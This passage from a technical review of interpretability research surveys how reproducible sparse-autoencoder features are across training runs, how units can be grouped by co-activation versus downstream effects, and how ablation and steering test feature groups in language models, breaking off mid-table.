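Gerasimov and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose, kept the order of the training text fixed. Runs that also differed in that order would probably agree less. The developers of Gemma Scope told Paulo and Belrose that they had used the same seed for every SAE in the collection. Another study, which matched features between neighbouring layers in that collection, may therefore have found more agreement than separately seeded SAEs would show.

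### What the unstable features do

A single unstable feature matters little on average. Unstable features fire less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%, so Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many of them to compensate. This still degraded the reconstruction much less than switching off the stable features did. It also degraded the model's predictions much less when the reconstruction replaced the model's activations.

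Unstable features often detect fragments of words, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable features more often detect phrases, such as "so as to". Among features with good automatic descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in the descriptions of 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 could distinguish stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy, though on only 100 examples.

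A feature with a clear description may not reappear in another SAE. Paulo and Belrose found a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but its best match in the other SAE was almost unrelated to it.

To test whether the recurrence depends on what the network has learned, Gerasimov and colleagues also trained the same kind of SAE on a GPT-2 with random weights. Over a wide range of matching thresholds, the share of stable features collapsed and most features were unstable, although their automatic descriptions could still score well. Stable features in the trained GPT-2 are therefore not just a product of the text or of the SAE training procedure, but this control doesn't show that the network uses them.

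### Shared subspaces

If a feature disappears in the next run, the new SAE may have missed that part of the activation space or described it with different atoms. Gerasimov and colleagues argue for the second explanation. The five-unit example has a similar ambiguity after PCA, because the two principal components look quite different from the two rotated components but lie in the same plane.

Unstable atoms occupied fewer dimensions than equally large sets of stable ones. Their effective rank, which counts dimensions but gives little weight to those the atoms barely use, was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable sets. The main dimensions from one seed also captured the unstable atoms of other seeds well.

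"Low-rank" is a loose description of a region with more than 450 dimensions, since a random subspace of that size would already capture about 60% of the squared length of an arbitrary direction. In a second, more specific test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise unstable features from their atoms in one SAE, then applied it to another. Its F1 score was about 0.7, almost the same as in the original SAE. Unstable features therefore tend to occupy the same region in every run, even if their individual directions change.

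One test of whether a shared subspace could cause the instability used artificial data built from 100 directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty directions were unrestricted, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the first 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but features for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time.

This shows that crowding many directions into few dimensions is enough to make them unstable. But different rotations within the plane can't fully explain the instability. Four atoms at right angles in the plane would put every direction in it within 45 degrees of one of them, so almost every feature would have a match. The learned atoms must lie partly outside the plane, or some runs must have very few atoms in it. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises from a shared subspace.

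### Predicting stability from one run

Training dozens of SAEs to find the stable features takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which features are stable from a single training run. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia 70M from three seeds. They called a feature stable if it had a match in both other SAEs and unstable if it had a match in neither. They left out features that matched in only one, which makes the prediction easier.

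Their classifier used six statistics, including how often a feature fires, how strongly it fires, and how much worse the reconstruction is without it. It reached an AUROC of 0.869, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one (chance is 0.5). Firing frequency alone reached only 0.610.

The best single statistic, at 0.816, was neighbour crowding, the average cosine similarity between an atom and its ten closest atoms in the same dictionary. Atoms in crowded regions were more stable. Lim and colleagues had expected isolated atoms to be more stable, because an SAE should have fewer possible ways to represent an isolated direction than to arrange atoms in a crowded region.

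A feature could have a false match in the other SAE simply because many atoms lie near it. Lim and colleagues checked for this by comparing when the matched features fire. The activations of a stable feature and its match had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. In the most crowded regions, the correlation with the best match was 0.95. The matches are therefore genuine, at least in what the features respond to.

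Lim and colleagues present this as evidence against the subspace account. It rules out one version, in which stable features match only because every run places some atom nearby. But the check covers stable features, while Gerasimov and colleagues use subspaces to explain the unstable ones. The measures of crowding also differ. One uses ten close neighbours to describe an atom's immediate surroundings, and the other uses effective rank to describe how a whole set of atoms is spread out. Unstable atoms could occupy fewer dimensions overall and still have few close neighbours, so both findings may be correct.

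The classifier also worked on other models. Trained on Pythia 70M, it scored 0.846 on Pythia 160M, almost as high as a classifier trained on that model's own features. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772 after Lim and colleagues had rescaled the six statistics to GPT-2's ranges, but only 0.414 without rescaling, which is worse than chance. Using the classifier on a new family of models therefore requires adjusting it first, but not training more SAEs.

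### Stability and reconstruction

Researchers can make features more stable by changing how they train the SAE, but these changes often have drawbacks. The table shows results from Gerasimov and colleagues for SAEs with 16,384 features at layer 7 of GPT-2. HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to reconstruct well with several different numbers of active features.

| SAE | Active features | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
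|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The L1 penalty gives by far the most stable features and the worst reconstruction. JumpReLU is a better compromise. It explains as much variance with 93 active features as TopK does with 80, and has a third as many unstable features.

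Gerasimov and colleagues largely avoided the loss in reconstruction quality by combining several SAEs. They pooled the features, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 that had the highest reappearance rates. After training on only about 2 million tokens, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as a standard one. Some features became less reproducible during this training, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction. The method also requires training several SAEs first.

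### Stable atoms with unstable activations

Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs with the same dictionary can activate different atoms on the same input without any loss in reconstruction. This matters for finding groups because researchers build co-activation graphs from the activations, not from the atoms.

The five-unit example shows the effect if the dictionary contains an atom for each ensemble and a third atom for their sum, (1, 1, 2, 1, 1). When both ensembles are on, one encoder might activate the first two atoms and another only the third. Both encoders reconstruct the data perfectly, but the phi coefficient between the first two atoms is 0 with the first encoder and −0.19 with the second, so the same dictionary gives two different graphs.

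Nelson and colleagues tried three changes to the TopK SAE. The first allows negative activations, so that one atom can replace two opposite ones. The second adds a penalty that keeps atoms used on the same inputs nearly at right angles to each other. The third computes the activations in five steps instead of one. The table shows the effect of adding these changes one after another in SAEs for Pythia 160M. The last column gives the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.

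| Version | Reconstruction error | Similarity of matched atoms | Overlap of active atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative activations | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With five encoding steps as well | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

Each input activates 40 atoms, so an overlap of 0.40 means that two runs have about 23 of them in common. With negative activations this rises to about 31. Nelson and colleagues describe their SAEs as both more stable and better at reconstruction. On artificial data the last version is much better at both, with an average atom similarity of 0.999 in the easier of two tests. On Pythia, however, the two versions with the most similar atoms reconstruct slightly worse than TopK, and the one that reconstructs best has the least similar atoms. (The activation values of this last version do differ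 less between runs than those of TopK.)

### Penalising large weights

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs for Pythia 70M. Among features still in use, the share found across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

With 40 active features per token, only 1,699 of the dictionary's 16,384 features survived. The gain isn't just the result of counting fewer features, because the number of stable features also rose, from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699). But a smaller dictionary without the penalty might do equally well. Jedryszek and Crook suspect this is largely true but leave the comparison for later work.

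Their baseline is also surprisingly unstable. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of features were stable in the same layer of the same model, though with a dictionary half as large and a looser matching rule. Training length may explain part of the difference. In Lim and colleagues' runs, the stable share of the features they classified rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that careful choices of architecture and training can make features highly consistent. A remedy should therefore be compared with a well-trained SAE of the same effective size.

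The penalty also made features more useful for steering. Jedryszek and Crook added a feature's direction to the model's activations while it wrote text, and another language model judged whether the text moved towards the feature's concept. Steering succeeded in 13.0% of attempts with the penalty and 6.3% without it. However, 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised SAE had no valid description, so the 13.0% covers only the other 185.

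### Changing the data

Training on more data from the same source can change an SAE's features considerably. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens each with one trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's strict rule to match features. For two types of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the shares of matching features were as follows.

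| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The reconstructions were already close to those of the 500-million-token SAE, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features have settled. To interpret these percentages, we would also need to know how well two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens agree, since even they wouldn't share all their features.

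The examples also show that a low matching threshold can pair features that respond to different kinds of text. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the feature from the small data set responded to medical words, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. A pair with a similarity above 0.8 responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs in both SAEs.

The training text can also affect how many features SAEs with different seeds share. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of SAEs with different seeds on each of several corpora. On Pythia 2.8B, two SAEs shared 13% of their features when trained on FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers, and 29% when trained on text the model had written. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to FLAN being unfamiliar to this version of Pythia, which had not been trained to follow instructions.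 Text written by the model had no such advantage over ordinary web text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share was about 10% with all three corpora they tried.

This experiment shows that some corpora give more reproducible features than others. It doesn't show whether SAEs trained on two different corpora find the same features, which would require matching features between the corpora. There is still little evidence from such matching.

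Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues ran a small test of whether groups of features are stable across datasets. They kept the SAE fixed, recomputed the activations on Python code, and clustered the features again. The ARI between the new and original clusters was 0.944. This is very high, but they generated both sets of text from templates, and the original set already contained some Python. They also grouped the features by surrounding tokens, and groups based on co-firing may be more sensitive to the text.

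### Do groups of features survive a new seed?

A group of features could be more stable than its members. If one SAE splits a concept into four features and another splits it differently, few of the individual features will match, but the two groups may still be active on the same texts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* raises the possibility that broad semantic clusters are more consistent across seeds than single features. The reproducible subspaces give this some support. The unstable activations that Nelson and colleagues found are evidence against it, because they can change a co-activation graph even if the atoms stay the same.

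A direct test would be to train several SAEs on the same network, cluster each one's features separately, and match the groups by their activity on the same texts. Separate SAEs are needed because clustering the same features again with another seed tests only the clustering. Comparing the result with random groups of the same size would also help, since the average activities of two large groups can correlate just because both follow the topic of a text.

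The evidence is also limited when researchers retrain the whole network. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four small language models trained from different seeds. It uses susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a model respond to small changes in the data. Maps of these values had a very similar overall shape in all four models, and particular patterns of text tended to cluster in similar places. The study also found differences that it didn't investigate. The similarities suggest that some large-scale structure recurs across seeds, but the study didn't test co-activation groups.

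Ghosh and colleagues also cite Lan and colleagues, who found similar feature spaces in different language models. Two models can have similar spaces overall without having the same groups, just as two SAEs can span the same subspace with different atoms.

### How long ensembles last in the cortex

Neuroscientists can test stability by recording the same neurons again weeks later, since they can't retrain a brain from another seed. *Long-term stability of cortical ensembles* (Pérez-Ortega, Alejandre-García and Yuste, 2021) used calcium imaging to follow neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice. Fewer than half of the neurons remained active across any two sessions. Those that did formed stable ensembles, which kept most of their neurons for up to 46 days, the longest period in the study. Other ensembles appeared in only one session. The neurons that stayed in an ensemble had stronger functional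 connections, meaning their activity was more closely related.

*Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex* reports that mouse neurons' responses to moving stripes stayed stable across sessions, while their responses to a repeated film gradually changed over several weeks. The correlations between neurons also changed more for the film. Groups would therefore look more stable in an experiment that used only stripes than in one that used films.

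Single neurons can change without the population's activity changing to the same extent. *Stable representation of a naturalistic movie emerges from episodic activity* reports that neurons' responses to films resembled their first-week responses less after five weeks than after two. The review *Multiple Approaches to the Investigation of Cell Assembly in Memory Research* describes a study by Driscoll and colleagues, who followed several hundred cells in the parietal cortex of mice for a month. The cells that carried information about the task changed over the weeks, but the population's activity had similar statistical properties each day.

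This resembles the unstable SAE features that span a reproducible subspace, but the causes are different. A language model's weights don't change while researchers train SAEs on it, so every difference between two seeds comes from the SAE. In a mouse, the brain changes, and the microscope may not record every neuron equally well in each session. The detection method can add further differences, which researchers can estimate by splitting a single recording and comparing the results, as Pompili and colleagues did.

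## Groups by shared inputs and groups by shared effects

A group can recur in every run and still have no effect on what the network computes. An activation matrix records when units fire, but not what later layers do with their activity. Suppose the five units feed two outputs, where output A is the sum of units 1 and 4, and output B is the sum of units 2 and 5. Units 1 and 2 always fire together but affect different outputs, so grouping by co-activation gives {1, 2} and {4, 5}. Grouping by shared effects gives {1, 4} and {2, 5}, even though units 1 and 4 fire independently. Unit 3 correlates with all the others but affects neither output. We can't discover these effects from the activation matrix, because changing the output weights would leave every activation unchanged.

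In a language model, two neurons might both fire on the word "bank" while later layers use only one of them. A neuron that detects "big" and one that detects "large" will rarely fire on the same token, but both could make "house" more likely as the next word. A neuron that responds to equations and one that responds to formal prose may be correlated only because both fire in scientific papers.

### Upstream and downstream similarity

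Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested whether the two kinds of grouping agree in small trained networks. They call two units similar upstream if they respond to inputs in similar ways, and similar downstream if changes to them have similar effects on the output or the loss. They used two measures of each kind of similarity. In the formulas below for the similarity of units i and j, hᵢ is the activation of unit i, x is the input, y is the network's outputs, L is its loss, and the sums are over K test inputs.

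Covariance (upstream): |Σ (hᵢ − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼ − h̄ⱼ)| / (K − 1)

Input sensitivity (upstream): |Σ (∂hᵢ/∂x) · (∂hⱼ/∂x)| / K

Output sensitivity (downstream): |Σ (∂y/∂hᵢ) · (∂y/∂hⱼ)| / K

Loss Hessian (downstream): |Σ ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ| / K

Covariance is high if two units are active on the same inputs. Input sensitivity is high if changing the same pixels changes both units. Output sensitivity is high if small changes to the two units move the outputs in the same direction. The Hessian measures how much a change in one unit alters the other's effect on the loss. In the five-unit example, units 1 and 2 have a covariance of 0.16 but an output sensitivity of 0, while units 1 and 4 have a covariance of 0 but an output sensitivity of 1.

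Because of the absolute values, units with exactly opposite activity or opposite effects also count as similar. Lange and colleagues also normalised each measure by dividing it by √(Sᵢᵢ Sⱼⱼ), where Sᵢᵢ is unit i's similarity with itself, which gave them eight measures in total. For covariance, the normalised version is the absolute Pearson correlation.

Lange and colleagues trained 270 networks to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST data set. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 units. The networks differed in regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Some had a penalty on squared weights (L2), some on absolute weights (L1), and others used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. They trained nine networks at each of 30 settings and discarded the 21 with less than 80% accuracy, which left 249. They used 500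 untrained networks as controls. For each layer and each measure, they looked for the partition with the highest Q.

### The clusters rarely match

The upstream measures usually gave similar clusters, as did the downstream measures, but there was little overlap between the clusters from the two families. The researchers had expected all eight measures to give similar clusters. Every comparison used the same layer of the same network, so only the choice of measure could cause the difference. The gap also appeared in untrained networks, and training narrowed it only slightly.

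Agreement among the downstream measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share a component, the sensitivity of the outputs to the hidden units. These networks use ReLU, so small changes in hidden units have linear effects on the outputs. The Hessian is therefore the output sensitivity with each output direction weighted by how sharply the loss curves along it. This overlap probably explains why much of the downstream agreement was already present before training. The upstream measures came to agree only through training, which suggests that both detect something the networks learned.

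Agreement also depended on regularisation, which the averages don't show. In weakly regularised networks, even the upstream measures agreed little with one another, so a mismatch with the downstream clusters is not surprising. Some of these layers may have had no clear clusters. Maximising Q returns a partition even when a layer has no clear clusters, and the number of clusters was usually between two and six in both trained and untrained networks. The mismatch is more informative in strongly regularised networks, where the upstream clusters were consistent. With a strong L1 penalty, upstream and downstream clusters agreed moderately, but only when the downstream measures were not normalised.

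Lange and colleagues expected the mismatch to hold more widely, but they tested only small networks on one task, digit recognition, which they acknowledged may not have a modular solution. They left larger networks and more structured data to later work.

### Why dropout raised Q

Dropout raised Q more than either weight penalty did, especially for the upstream measures and in the first hidden layer. Lange and colleagues had predicted the opposite because they thought dropout would spread each function over many units.

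The likely reason is redundancy. If dropout switches off half the units at random, a network loses information held by a single unit half the time. With four copies, it loses the information only 6% of the time, so training favours units that behave like copies of one another. Copies have very similar activations and therefore form clear clusters.

Q can rise a lot in this way even if the groups stay the same. Suppose a layer of 64 units has four groups of 16, with a similarity of 0.2 between units in different groups. If the similarity within groups rises from 0.3 to 0.8, making the members near-copies, Q rises from 0.07 to 0.31. The number of clusters in the trained networks likewise changed little as dropout increased. A high Q can therefore mean that a network has several copies of each unit rather than parts that do different jobs.

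### Features that detect and features that act

SAE features in language models show a related split. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave features of Gemma 2 2B and 9B two scores. For each feature, they found the 20 tokens that its atom would promote most if the model passed it straight to its output. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20. The output score measures how much more likely the best of the 20 becomes when they amplify the feature on a neutral prompt.

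Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of each model, most features had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third this was reversed, and in between both scores were low. For example, a feature at layer 8 that fires on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write about hair.

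The activity of a single feature is therefore a poor guide to its effect. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that the features most correlated with a behaviour are not the best for steering towards it. But the scores don't show that upstream and downstream measures would group features differently. The hair feature might fire wherever the next word is likely to be "hair", and other features with the same effect might fire in the same places. Both kinds of measure would then group these features together, even though all their input scores are zero.

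Feature absorption gives a clearer example of features that share an effect but never fire together. In the nested version of the five-unit example, the two atoms the SAE learns are never active at the same time, so a co-activation graph would not group them. Yet they have a cosine similarity of 0.82, so they send much the same signal downstream. The post *looking for feature absorption automatically* proposes using such shared effects to detect absorption, by removing one feature at a time from the first SAE and checking which features change in a second SAE trained on the same layer or a nearby one. If two features in the first SAE affect some of the same features in the second, one may have absorbed part of the other. The argument is heuristic, and two features could also share effects for other reasons.

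### When one feature has many effects

Grouping units by their effects is simplest if each unit has roughly the same effect every time. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this is true of features, using a method called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. The method examines how the effect of removing one feature varies between contexts, but doesn't sort features into groups.

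In each context where a feature is active, they ran the model with and without that feature and recorded the change in the logits, the scores from which the model calculates the probability of each possible next token. One of their statistics is the average cosine similarity between these changes over all pairs of contexts. It is 1 if removing the feature always moves the logits in the same direction. For a feature that helps to copy words, the average would be about 0.5 if the word were "apple" in half of the contexts and "car" in the other half, and the two effects were unrelated. It would be near 0 if the word were different in every context.

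The tests used three types of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Some features came from a search for features that control facts about which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 that were active in enough contexts, only 25 had effects in a single consistent direction. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the type of SAE, had effects that varied within a few dimensions. Other features were active on almost every example of tasks such as copying, translation and applying made-up rules. Of 239 such cases, three had effects in a consistent direction and three had effects that varied within a few dimensions. The effects were diffuse in 74 cases and fitted none of the categories in the other 159.

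Removing a feature always changes the residual stream along the direction of its atom, so the variation in its effects comes from the later layers. For example, two features that both support copying promote different words in different contexts. If we average each feature's effects over many contexts before comparing the features, the effects on different words largely cancel, and the features may look unrelated. Output sensitivity avoids this by comparing the effects on each input first and averaging afterwards. It would count the two features as similar because both promote "apple" in one context and "car" in another.

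### Neurons selected by task

Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, compared two ways of grouping neurons in two larger models, the image classifier ViT and the language model Mistral 7B. One method selected the neurons most specific to each category of images or text by comparing each neuron's average activity on that category with its activity on general data. They selected enough neurons that removing them lowered accuracy on the category by a set amount, such as 20% for text. This took about 3.4% of Mistral's MLP neurons on average. The other method divided every layer into equal-sized clusters of neurons with similar input weights, as in one version of "MoEfication".

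If the two methods agreed, each category's neurons would be concentrated in a few clusters. They were more concentrated in the trained models than in models with random weights. In Mistral, the match was better in the early and late layers than in the middle. However, the pattern of overlap between the neurons selected for different categories was partly the same in the trained and random models, probably because similar texts produce similar activity even in an untrained network.

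Input weights determine what a neuron responds to, and the ranking of neurons for each category also depends only on their activity, so this was not a test of upstream against downstream similarity. The removals do measure effects, and some of their results were unexpected. Removing the neurons selected for philosophy papers lowered accuracy on those papers to 78% of its original level, but lowered accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44%. A neuron's selectivity for one kind of text can therefore be a poor guide to where removing it lowers accuracy most.

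Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, instead selected neurons by their estimated effects. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of similar prompts with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, they multiplied the difference in its activation between the two prompts by the gradient of the difference between the answers' logits. The product estimates how much the choice of answer would change if the neuron had its activation from the other prompt.

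They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. The overlap between these sets averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two random sets of this size would overlap by only about 0.05%, so even tasks in different domains share many more neurons than expected by chance. Clustering the tasks by their overlaps came close to recovering the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 0.78.

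Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, which could produce the same pattern. GPT-2 gives some evidence against this, because it can represent the meanings of social and physical words but performs no better than chance on the reasoning tasks, and its neurons separated only language from everything else. Han and colleagues also found that the overlaps contained information beyond the similarity of the prompts. But their clusters are groups of tasks, and they did not check whether the neurons in each set fire together on ordinary text.

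We can also use attribution to select the units and activations to group them. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", we could find the SAE features that contributed most to the answer "Austin". We could then run the model on short probe prompts about Dallas, Texas and capital cities, and group the features by the words on which they activate most strongly. Because this groups features by what activates them, two features in the "Texas" group could still affect the answer in different ways.

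*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* combines both kinds of information in a single clustering, but it groups a model's possible continuations of a prompt rather than its units. Clustering by both meaning and attribution revealed types of continuation that clustering by either one alone missed.

### Grouping neurons by attribution

The closest test of the mismatch in a large language model comes from Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They looked for groups of neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions of Llama 3.1 8B. The attribution of neuron i is

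aᵢ = |hᵢ · ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂hᵢ|,

where ŷ is the token that the model considers most likely to come next. A neuron scores highly only if it is active and the prediction is sensitive to it. The calculation recovered 61% to 93% of the neurons that earlier work had linked to four kinds of arithmetic.

For each prompt, the method takes the five neurons with the highest attribution in each layer. It links neurons that appear together in these lists much more often than expected from how often each appears, then runs the Leiden algorithm at several resolutions. Apart from using attributions, this is the same procedure as clustering a co-activation graph, so replacing the attributions with activations shows how much the choice between them matters.

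They made this comparison using a million prompts and tested the resulting groups on about 850,000 new ones. A group counted as explaining a prompt if, within at least one layer, removing the group substantially changed the prediction, but keeping it and removing nearly all the other MLP neurons did not.

| Basis for choosing the top neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
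| Standardised activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × size of output weights | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Attribution-based groups with shuffled members | 2.91% |

Groups based only on activations did slightly worse than shuffled groups. This suggests that the mismatch persists in a much larger network, but the comparison puts activation-based groups at a disadvantage. The shuffled groups contain only neurons from attribution-based groups that had explained at least one prompt, so their members were already known to be influential. The test also measures effects on the prediction, which is what the gradient estimates. A correlation over all tokens might also have done better than the cruder measure of co-activation used here, which was whether neurons were among the five most active in a layer.

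The attribution-based groups also seem to be of a different kind. Of the 5,281 that a language model labelled, 42% mainly completed common phrases such as "each other", 20% mainly adjusted the probability of a particular word, and only 9% concerned a topic. Topics were much more common among the co-firing groups of Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, who used a longer window, which may explain part of the difference.

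Attribution graphs also miss some relationships, because they link two neurons only if both influence a prediction on the same prompt. Detectors for "big" and "large" might both promote "house", but they would do so on different prompts. In the five-unit example, an attribution graph for output A would not link units 1 and 2, since only unit 1 affects A. It also would not link units 1 and 4, which affect A on independent occasions, although output sensitivity would.

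Redundancy can also hide a neuron's role if we test it alone. One group of six neurons helps the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them barely changed the prediction, but removing all six changed it drastically. But in another group, which copies words from the context, one neuron was critical by itself.

Groups based on co-activation and groups based on effects sometimes agree in large models. Li and colleagues compared co-firing groups with atom directions, which determine what a feature adds to the residual stream. Their results suggest that the two groupings partly agree on broad groups, such as features for code and for prose. Deng and colleagues also found small sets of co-activating features whose removal changed the model's output in predictable ways. But none of these studies repeats the comparison by Lange and colleagues in a language model,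 which would mean clustering the same neurons once by activity and once by effects, then measuring how well the two partitions agree. Shilov and colleagues built both kinds of graph, but they compared how many prompts the groups explained, not which neurons they shared.

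## Intervening on whole groups

Gradients and attributions only estimate what would happen if a unit's activity changed. To find out whether a network uses a group, researchers change the activity of all the group's units and observe the output. Ablation removes the activity to test whether the output depends on the group, while steering raises it to test whether the group can produce a particular result. Their results can differ because ablation may change nothing if other units do the same job, and strong steering may force an output that the group never causes at its normal level of activity. A claim about a group's function is therefore stronger if it rests on both.

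### What a convincing test needs

Removing almost any large group of units does some damage, so the size of an effect means little without comparisons.

| Comparison | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Random groups of the same size and similar activity | Any such group would have the same effect |
| The most effective single member | One unit does all the work |
| Unrelated tasks | The intervention damages the network in general |
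| New inputs | The effect is limited to the examples that led researchers to the group |

A random comparison group needs to be about as active as the group being tested, because setting a silent unit to zero changes nothing. A group that fires on 20% of inputs will usually do more damage when switched off than one that fires on 1%, regardless of what the two groups do. Gerasimov and colleagues allowed for this by switching off four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

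The five-unit example shows why the effect of removing a group should be compared with the effect of removing its best single member. If output A is the sum of units 1 and 4, removing unit 1 changes A exactly as much as removing all of {1, 2, 3}. Testing on new inputs matters most when researchers choose a group by its effect. If they try 50 groups and keep the one whose removal changes an answer most, removing that group again will change the same answer.

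Setting activity to zero can also put a network into a state it never normally enters. When both ensembles in the five-unit example are on, the column is (1, 1, 2, 1, 1). Setting units 1, 2 and 3 to zero leaves (0, 0, 0, 1, 1), which never normally occurs because unit 3 is active whenever units 4 and 5 are. Later layers were not trained on such a state, so their errors may have little to do with what ensemble 1 does. Replacing the three activities with their averages gives (0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 1, 1), which never normally occurs either.

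Two other methods leave (0, 0, 1, 1, 1), the normal column for ensemble 2 alone. One subtracts only ensemble 1's contribution, which requires knowing its atom. The other copies the activities of units 1, 2 and 3 from a second input that differs only in ensemble 1, which requires finding such an input.

### Steering to a chosen answer

Deng and colleagues tested groups built from co-activation by trying to make a language model give a specific wrong answer. They used Gemma 2 2B and a public SAE with 16,384 features for the residual stream at each layer. Each prompt combined a concept with a relation, such as China with "capital city". They built the groups separately for each prompt:

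1. In each layer, keep every feature that is among the five most active on at least one token.
2. Link two features in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens have a Pearson correlation above 0.9.
3. Remove features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large collection of text, because these are active in many unrelated contexts.
4. Treat each connected set of the remaining features as a component.

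A correlation threshold of 0.9 is not very strict here, because the prompts have only a few dozen tokens. Two features that fire only on the single token "China" have a correlation of exactly 1. The residual stream also carries much of its content from one layer to the next, so a component may consist partly of one signal that each layer's SAE detects again.

The concepts and relations came from three tasks, all of which the model could do perfectly. In the first, it gave the capital, currency or language of one of ten countries. In the second, it translated one of 11 English words into Spanish, French or German. In the third, it gave a synonym, an antonym, the past tense, the capitalised form or the first letter of one of eight verbs.

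For most prompts, only a few components had a large effect when ablated. For a prompt about China's capital, the unablated model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Removing the China component shifted its prediction to other capitals, with Madrid at 39% and Warsaw at 10%. Removing the capital component made "the" the most likely next word, with "China" second and "Beijing" third. Apparently, the first ablation removed information about which country the prompt named, while the second removed the information that the answer should be a capital.

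To steer the model, Deng and colleagues removed the component that matched the prompt and amplified another one. They also used a question format different from the one they had used to find the components. When they asked for China's language but replaced the China component with the Nigeria component, the model answered "English" with a probability of 71%. The table shows how often steering produced the intended answer.

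| Task and method | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts, components | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Country facts, best single feature | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| Word translation, components | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation, components | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The results for countries are strong evidence that the components affect the answer. General damage could make the model wrong, but it would rarely make the model name Nigeria's official language, so the lack of matched random groups in the main experiments matters less than if they had used only ablation. A more useful comparison would amplify all rare features that fire on the word "Nigeria", whether or not the co-activation graph links them. This would show whether the graph adds anything to a simple list of active features.

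The gain over a single feature, 10 to 15 percentage points, is also hard to interpret. A component acts in many layers and a single feature in only one, so the gain could come from repeating the same signal rather than from combining features with different roles. Deng and colleagues also chose the single feature whose removal changed the output most, and another feature might have worked better for steering.

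Steering mostly failed on verbs. It changed the relation to first letter 81% of the time, but never to synonym, antonym or past tense. When Deng and colleagues steered towards "sink" in past-tense prompts, the model sometimes wrote "sought" or "slid", so they suggest that the component for "sink" may represent words starting with s. They also suspect that the model handles relations such as antonyms mainly in its attention heads, which move information between tokens.

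The verb components were not specific either. The next table shows the model's accuracy after ablation. Results for the same task exclude the concept and relation whose components were removed.

| Components removed | Country facts | Word translation | Verb transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Word translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
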